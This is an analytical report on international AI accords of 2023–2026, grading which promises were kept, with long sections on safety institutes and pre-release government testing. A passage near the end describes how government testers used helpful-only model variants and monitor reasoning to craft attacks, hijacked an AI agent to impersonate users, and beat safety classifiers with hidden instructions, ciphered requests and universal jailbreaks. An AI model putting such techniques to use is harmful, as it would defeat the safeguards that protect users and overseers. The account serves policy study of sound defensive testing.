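# Why AI accords of 2023–2026 delivered reports and institutions but few behavioral constraints

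## The accords and the two kinds of promise they contain

Between 2023 and 2026, governments and AI companies signed a series of accords on advanced AI, most of which were not legally binding. The signatories largely kept their promises to publish reports, hold meetings and set up institutions. Their promises to restrict what they build, give outsiders access and agree on common limits mostly lapsed or were only partly kept.

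An accord here means a declaration, statement, code or set of commitments that governments agree to among themselves, or that companies agree to at governments' request. Nearly all of these texts concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. They respond to concerns that such models could help people build biological weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape their operators' control.

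Several factors might explain this pattern. Reports and meetings take little effort, so a promise to produce them may be a shallow commitment, one that requires little beyond what the signatory would have done anyway. Signatories that restrain themselves lose ground to rivals that do not, and this incentive against restraint is called race pressure. New governments drop what their predecessors signed. Most accords also lacked verification, meaning a way for others to check that a signatory does what it promised. A more hopeful reading is that reports and institutions are the first stage of stricter rules. The Biden administration took that view of its own 2023 accord, calling it "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

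### The accords in order

- July 2023: seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They covered testing, public reporting, the labelling of AI-made content and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.
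- October 2023: the G7 governments called on AI developers to follow eleven voluntary actions, in a text that Japan’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs carries as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.
- November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union, with both the United States and China among them, agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, at the first of a series of AI summits. The UK Government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
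- May 2024: the Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration with an annexed statement on safety science, and a longer statement by ministers, all of which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed none of them. Sixteen companies separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments for short, and others joined later.
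- February 2025: the Paris summit ended in a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it, as Bello (2026) recounts in *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*.
- February 2026: the New Delhi summit ended in a declaration that the United States and China both endorsed. The official list, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund.
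- November 2026: nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency calls the Paris Call. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. It is less than a month old, too young to grade.

There are two other groups of texts, one military and one legal. The military group includes an American-led political declaration of 2023 on the responsible military use of AI, the documents of a separate series of military AI summits, and a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The legal group consists chiefly of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year.

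The summits have no permanent office to follow up on earlier promises. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes informal structures, agendas set by each host country, and an ad hoc secretariat. After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, committed in its post *Building Momentum* to track what signatories had agreed to at each summit and how far they had carried it out. Outsiders therefore have to assess compliance, and they must first decide what counts as a promise.

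### What counts as a promise, and as keeping one

The G7 Research Group faced the same problem with G7 leaders' communiqués. In *Background on Compliance Assessments*, it counts only a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" to take some future action. This excludes most of the text of a typical AI accord, which lists things the signatories recognise, affirm or welcome.

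The remaining promises are of two kinds. A deliverable promise commits a signatory to publish something, hold a meeting or set up a body, such as an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI). Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and America's the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A behavioral constraint limits what a signatory may do or requires it to open itself to outside scrutiny. Examples include promises not to release a dangerous model, to accept an agreed limit, or to allow pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its release.

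Transparency promises can look like either deliverables or constraints. A company's promise to report on its own model is a deliverable because the company chooses what goes in, while a promise to give outside testers access is a constraint because they may find things the company would rather they didn't.

A promise is kept if the signatories did in substance what they promised by the stated date. It is partly kept if they did it late or in a weaker form, or if only some of them did it. It has lapsed if they did not do it and no longer pursue it.

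None of these grades depends on legal force. Governments have settled wording for texts that do not bind them. The Inner Temple Library's *FAQs Researching Treaties* notes that memoranda of understanding use different terminology from treaties. Treaty parties "shall" do something, while participants in a non-binding arrangement typically "will" or "intend to" do it. In one sample clause from the Council of Europe's *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, participants "intend to meet within the next sixty days". The clause is not legally binding, but anyone could check after sixty days whether they had met.

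The White House commitments lack that kind of precision, which makes them much harder to grade. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the wording gave no "decidable criteria" for fulfilment, so they wrote their own. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

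The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public document. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have security reasons for not disclosing how they protect their weights, so a company that scored zero might still guard them well. A zero is therefore not enough to conclude that a company let its promise lapse, nor is it evidence that the company kept it.

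### Five sentences from Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration is a good text to practise on because it is short and its sentences range from a plain promise to advice.

| Wording | Type | Could anyone judge it kept or broken? |
|---|---|---|
| "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Deliverable promise (a meeting) | Yes |
| "we resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Deliverable promise (a body) | Only loosely: it has no date, and existing collaborations count |
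| "identify, understand and as appropriate act" | Possible behavioral constraint, in the last word | No |
| "building respective risk-based policies across our countries" | Possible behavioral constraint | No: each country decides what its policy contains |
| "We encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency" | No promise: advice to others | No |

Only the first promise could clearly be broken, and the governments kept it by meeting in Seoul in May 2024. The network of safety institutes that convened in San Francisco that November could reasonably count as fulfilling the second, although a few joint research projects would arguably have satisfied the wording too.

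In the third, the governments resolved to cooperate to identify and understand risks, without conditions, but to act only "as appropriate." The fourth allows approaches to differ according to national circumstances, so a government that passed a strict law and one that passed none could both say that their policy suited those circumstances.

Counting the last three as lapsed would be a mistake, because nobody could have broken them. It would also exaggerate the finding that constraints fail. They do show that constraints are lost partly in drafting, before anyone has signed.

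The Declaration was also only part of what came out of Bletchley. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, lists five concrete announcements that accompanied it. Four were deliverables: a permanent British safety institute, an international advisory panel, a report on the state of the science, and further summits. The fifth was a behavioral constraint, an agreement that developers would submit models for governments to test. It was the only promise at the summit to open companies to outside scrutiny, and it was not in the Declaration.

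### What hedges do

If a company promises to share its test results "as appropriate", it can withhold them without breaking the promise whenever it judges that sharing would be inappropriate. The Hiroshima code uses this phrase or a variant, such as "where appropriate" or "as appropriate and relevant", more than a dozen times in its eight pages.

Other hedges apply to the outcome. Signatories who say they will act "with the ambition of" reaching a result have promised only to try, so they can fail without breaking their word. The second White House commitment, to "work toward information sharing", has the same kind of hedge.

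A narrow scope can also weaken a promise. Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had already released, so models that only matched those of a company's rivals were not covered. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the standard of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

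The New Delhi Declaration is even less binding and contains almost nothing that a signatory could fail to do. Its signatories "take note" of various initiatives six times, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without supporting them, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

Hedges can be legitimate when one sentence has to cover 29 governments, or companies in quite different businesses. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House asked firms that mostly do not develop models to secure their model weights, which made little sense. Adding "as appropriate" would have fixed this. Wang and colleagues instead propose specifying which companies each promise applies to and what evidence would show that a company had kept it. This gives the same flexibility without letting signatories judge their own compliance, but the parties would have to settle their disagreements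 before signing, and often they can sign only because the wording is vague.

### Mixed promises, and promises to agree a limit later

The Seoul Commitments contain both kinds of promise, so they should be coded clause by clause. The companies promised a deliverable with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework describes how a company assesses severe risks and what it will do when a risk threshold is reached. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk beyond which the company will not build or release a model without added safeguards.

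The constraint appears later in the full text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), where the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This clause omits the qualifier "as appropriate". But each company sets its own thresholds, so whether anyone could detect a violation depends on how precisely the company defines them.

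The hardest case is a promise to agree on a limit later. At Seoul, ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025. This wording expresses only a plan and an ambition, and even complete success would have produced proposals to discuss rather than an agreed limit.

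Read literally, that is a deliverable promise. This report counts it as a borderline behavioral constraint because the hard part would have been getting governments to agree how much risk is too much, and a government that has endorsed such a limit finds it harder to let its own companies exceed it. The G7 governments' promise in the Hiroshima code to develop proposals for monitoring tools looks similar, but it counts as a deliverable because a proposed tool commits nobody to a limit.

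Someone could reasonably code the Seoul promise the other way, and the choice affects the result. As a failed constraint, it supports the pattern, but as a failed deliverable, it is a counterexample, because governments did not manage even to produce a document.

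## The scientific report and the network of safety institutes

The largest document that governments promised to support at Bletchley was a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, due before the next summit. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out its terms, which ruled out policy recommendations. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the full *International AI Safety Report* followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The promise counts as kept, although only the interim version met the original deadline. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts worked on the report, and neither governments nor industry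 influenced its content. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. China again nominated an adviser, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

The United Nations has since created its own 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026. The panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

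### A network that began as an ambition

The network of safety institutes grew out of a much weaker text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which was annexed to the leaders' declaration at Seoul. In it, ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They set no date or budget and did not name the partners. They wrote that their joint work "may include" common evaluations and the sharing of information about models "as appropriate".

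Governments barely promised to form the network, yet it held its first meeting six months later. The ministers' "ambition" on risk thresholds was worded just as softly, but governments did not act on it, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took the chair. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join in their own names, while Kenya joined without having signed. The most detailed account is *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. In it, the members describe the network as a "forum"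 for technical expertise. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. A government is unlikely to object to any of these criteria, and none of them sets a limit on acceptable risk.

At the same time, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-made images, text and audio that people can use for fraud or abuse. The money was not for running the network. The American share was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency, and also covered other AI work in the countries it assisted. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Private foundations, together with a fund set up by AI developers and philanthropies, added $4.25 million. These sums come to about $11 million only if one counts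 a single year of the Korean and Australian money, so the full pledge was somewhat larger than the announced total.

The members had also finished a first joint test, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. They evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are invented details in answers that should rest only on a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in how testers set up a test, or optimised the model to run, could change the results. Two governments that get different scores from the same model would struggle to enforce a common limit on it. The exercise required nothing of Meta, which had already published the model's weights, so the institutes could test it without anyone's permission.

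The network did not complete its first guidance document until the summer of 2026, when members discussed it at a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep logs. The guidance is for third-party evaluators. Three members published their own papers alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than bare models, and France's wrote about what to test first when time and computing power are short. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

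This is useful technical work, and any later rule on frontier models would need something like it. Nobody has to follow it, though.

### New names and narrower purposes

By the end of 2025 the British and American institutes and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names, and the American institute has since changed its name again.

| Original name | Later names |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (United Kingdom, November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
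| AI Safety Institute (United States, 2024) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a very wide brief for the British institute, ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. When the institute was renamed in 2025, ministers turned it towards risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and removed bias from its brief. It continued to test models and host the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

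The American change went further. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had left the institute out of the Paris summit in February 2025. Within a week of that article, on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, without the word "safety". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his pledge that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's agreements with companies were voluntary. Reporters at FedScoop thought the institute's main role looked more or less the same.

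That is fair as far as the testing goes, but the mandate now contains tasks that fit poorly with an international safety project. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists comparing American systems with those of adversaries and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. The centre is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". So a founding member of the network is instructed to resist some rules that other members might want to write. The second renaming probably means very little. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump ordered the whole executive branch in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

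The network changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that all ten members, including the United States, stayed, and attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CAISI, which hosted the meeting, wrote in an account published by NIST that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts. It said the network's purpose was to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", wording that few of the other members would have chosen.

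### What CAISI may publish

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber operations. It gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and left NIST with a consultative role. A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the American centre, CAISI, to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the directive to pause, which came amid concern that people could use new models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to go on evaluating models internally.

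Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he supported the government's security aims but asked it to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". Besides a scientific reason, he gave a competitive one: CAISI's public reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

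The centre still released some work during the pause, including NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. This evaluated another Chinese model, which the centre judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. But in November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts could be right if the pause mainly affected work on American models, but that is a guess.

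The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

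None of this broke an accord. The governments at Seoul had only commended the work of creating institutes. They had not promised that an institute would be independent, publish, or keep the same purpose. A government can therefore keep its promise to have an institute while changing most of what made it valuable. It is correct to grade these promises as kept, but they required little.

### Who paid, and who could have said no

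Britain provided much of the support for the scientific report. It commissioned the report and agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a "suitable long-term international home". They had not found one by the second edition. That edition's contributor list names nine secretariat staff from the British institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Most other governments only had to nominate an adviser.

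Running a testing institute costs more, and governments fund theirs at very different levels. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. A think tank cited in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) puts the American total since 2024 at $30 million, less than similar centres in Canada and Singapore have received, and wants Congress to provide $50–100 million a year. Britain spends a significant amount to keep its promise, but no accord obliged it to spend that much, and the American government could keep its own institute going on far less.

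Hardly anyone had to give anything up for the scientific report or the network of safety institutes. Governments' advisers could comment on drafts of the report but had no veto, because the writing team had full discretion over the text. The British government has compared the report to those of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers governments approve line by line. Bengio's team needed no such approval, and the second edition came out on time without American backing. The network is also hard to block, because members bring their own work and pay for their own institutes, and one that loses interest can do less without stopping the others. A shared limit on AI development would survive partial participation much less well, at least if the absent country were home to the leading developers.

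These bodies cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and their network can only publish advice. The American centre works through voluntary agreements and standards, and the June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The British institute's founding announcement assigns it testing and research but no authority over releases. Both institutes need companies' consent to see unreleased models.

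In June 2026, the White House forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model, citing security concerns (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). The order did not come from CAISI, and the government was not acting under any of the accords.

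## Government testing of models before release

In November 2023 the British government announced that the leading developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before the public could use them. Such testing would be a behavioral constraint, because it takes time that a company would rather spend selling the model.

### What ministers announced

In June 2023, before the Bletchley summit, then prime minister Rishi Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. Because of the "or", a company could meet the commitment as Sunak described it by giving British researchers priority access to a model that was already on sale.

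Sunak made a stronger claim in his closing speech at the summit on 2 November. He announced a "landmark agreement" under which like-minded governments and AI companies would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released", and he welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A week later his government told Parliament that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

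Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, gave the most specific account in his evidence to MPs, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. He expected those models in 2024. The nine were the seven original signatories of the White House commitments, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

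Clifford also explained why the companies' own testing would not be enough. Companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that governments have. In addition, OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4 before release. He did not expect another model to be tested for that long, because "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large".

### What the participants put in writing

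The written outcome of the session is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It is a chair's statement, meaning the host's account of what the participants concluded. They were the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with the nine companies. These are the passages that come closest to a promise about testing:

| Wording | Who would act | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
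| "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" | Everyone | Nothing specific |
| "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" | Developers | Test their own models |
| "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed" | Governments, which would see that outside tests happen | Nothing that anyone has to do by a given date |
| "Governments plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability" | Governments | Spend some money on testing, if circumstances allow |
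| "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately" | Governments | Plan to share test results with countries where the model will be in use |

This statement does not commit any company to giving anyone access to a model. When an MP asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred her to the statement and said that in it "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but it contains no such sentence.

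The statement also gives governments the task of ensuring that outside evaluations take place for frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Countries where a model is only used remain responsible for protecting their citizens, but the statement gives them no right to test it. Most of the nine companies were American, so this wording gave the American government priority in testing most of the models Britain wanted to see. It seems to have drawn little attention in 2023.

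### Whether any company bound itself

British officials' consistent accounts support the view that the companies did make a promise. Sunak, Clifford and the ministerial statement all described an agreement on testing before release, and Clifford said without qualification that all nine companies had "signed up". He also told MPs that Britain was negotiating access agreements with the three leading labs, and that these were "very complex documents". Officials probably would not have been negotiating the terms of access unless the labs had agreed to give some.

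The text is evidence against the claim that nine companies accepted a duty to submit their models, because the host government had every reason to write down such a duty and did not. The UK government's press release that day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes Sunak calling the outcome a "historic agreement". It also quotes two company heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both praise the new British institute, and Amodei looks forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentions handing over a model. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted the same day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

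Clifford said the agreement was voluntary and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". No company bound itself in any text that the participants published at Bletchley. There was probably an oral understanding, and the access agreements may have contained firmer terms, but without the documents outsiders cannot tell which models were covered or how long the testers were to have. This makes it difficult to accuse any company of breaking its word. The vagueness also suited both sides at the time, since Sunak could announce a landmark agreement and the companies could wait to see what it would involve.

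### The first models after Bletchley

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British institute access to models before release. Only London-based Google DeepMind had done so, according to the summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and could still have complied.

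Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he said the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Both men raised practical objections, and neither is quoted as denying that there had been an agreement, which is some evidence that one existed.

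The British institute could run tests by then. Shortly before the Seoul summit, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced its first published results. They covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, the models' safeguards and their ability to act autonomously. But the models it tested were already publicly available.

In May 2024, in its last report before the general election, the House of Commons committee that had questioned Clifford recommended that the government list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made changes or declined to make them. If any developer had refused access, the government should name it and give the developer's reasons. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the recommendation at length.

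In its report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was careful to say that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. Its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the word "reported" and described a refusal as "in contravention of the agreement". MPs were thus treating the agreement as settled within seven months of the summit, although nobody had published its terms.

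The reply came from the Labour government that took office that July. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, the government said that the institute was working with multiple developers, but that ministers could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing but described its work with developers as voluntary. They also intended to legislate for the companies building the most powerful models.

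In July 2025, a minister answering a question about mandatory pre-deployment testing again promised AI legislation (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By the following April, the emphasis had shifted. Asked about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan replied that for most AI systems, regulation should apply where people use them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute still needed companies' consent for access that autumn.

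### Access without a duty

Access improved in August 2024, when the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. In the following months, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. These agreements were also voluntary, but each was between a named company and a named agency, so they came closer to a promise than anything in the Bletchley statement.

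In 2024, only Google gave the British institute early access. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and that August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul Commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside bodies, including the British institute, had checked the model.

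The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Under the Seoul Commitments, a company should explain how, "if at all", outside bodies such as governments take part in assessing its models. This is only a duty to disclose, so a company could meet it by saying that it had involved nobody. The lawmakers had a good case that Google had been slow to publish safety information. On access, Google's reply did not settle the question of testing before release, which had been raised at Bletchley, because the institute could have checked the model after the public already had it. Google did not have to say more, because no published agreement fixed the timing.

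Later in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the two institutes, which involved the deepest access on record. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the testers received and found.

The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, using material that customers don't see. This included "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and the written reasoning of the automated monitors that check for misuse. Testers can use the variants to measure what a model can do if its safeguards fail, and the monitors' reasoning to learn why an attack got through and design a better one. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the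 programs that screen for dangerous content.

CAISI, the American centre, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take remote control of the systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

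Both institutes attacked successive versions of the classifiers protecting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past the classifiers with hidden instructions and requests written in cipher, and found universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Anthropic changed the system's design as a result.

This went well beyond what Clifford had described in 2023, when Britain wanted to test models in the form the public would get. It did not ask for the weights, and its one special condition was that companies would not use the testers' inputs in future versions of a model. By 2025, testers were getting versions that would never be released, and companies were acting on the results.

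These findings support only limited conclusions because they come from companies describing a collaboration that went well, and the companies had little reason to publicise one that went badly. They report repairs, but no case in which a company delayed or cancelled a release because a government tester objected. A behavioral constraint would sometimes have to cause such a delay or cancellation.

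The overall record is also hard to check. In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) said in October 2025 that the British institute had tested over 30 models, a figure that includes tests after release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that for commercial and security reasons the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it has been able to test.

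This discretion probably helps the institute, because companies are more likely to cooperate with a tester that will not embarrass them. But it also rules out the only penalty the Commons committee had proposed, naming companies that refused.

### The American framework of August 2026

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August 2026 a White House official had said the cyber-testing framework President Trump ordered in June was complete. The framework came a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. The tests, which companies may decline, measure whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks and are meant to take place before wide release.

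*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the process are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how the government tests for hacking ability would help hackers. But without access to the framework, outsiders cannot hold anyone to it. At Bletchley, they could at least compare a public statement with the prime minister's speech.

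The framework gave the American government its own testing process, run largely by security agencies. It is narrower than the Bletchley statement, which also covered risks to society, and it is not an accord in the sense used here. The process affected Britain within two months.

### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was also one of the officials behind the pause in CAISI's public reports.

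A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding software flaws could endanger anyone who has not yet patched their systems. The official also gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was either recent or loosely applied, because the British institute had typically tested models before release.

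Anthropic appears to have complied. Earlier in September it had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to a group of American organisations. It said it was working with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is less clear whether it also withheld its models from the institute.

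Once a model is released to the public, the British institute can presumably test the same version as any other customer, as it did in April 2024. But it loses the chance to test before launch, when a company can still fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, and possibly also loses access to the non-public versions that made the 2025 work so productive.

The interruption seems to have been short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which carried the Reuters account, described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the public evidence for the reversal is a newspaper report. *UK to call for AI security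 as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

The reversal reportedly allows companies to share their models with the British institute but does not require them to. The administration could presumably make the same request about the next model.

### Why access grew, and how to grade the promise

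The companies seem to have given more access over time mainly because the testing helped them. The institutes have specialists in weapons and cyber-attacks, and some secret knowledge, and they found flaws that the companies had missed. In return, the companies apparently gave up only staff time and some privacy, and the institutes had no power to stop a release. A sensible company would accept those terms without a treaty. It would have less reason to accept if the testers could delay a launch, so the absence of a duty may partly explain why access became so deep.

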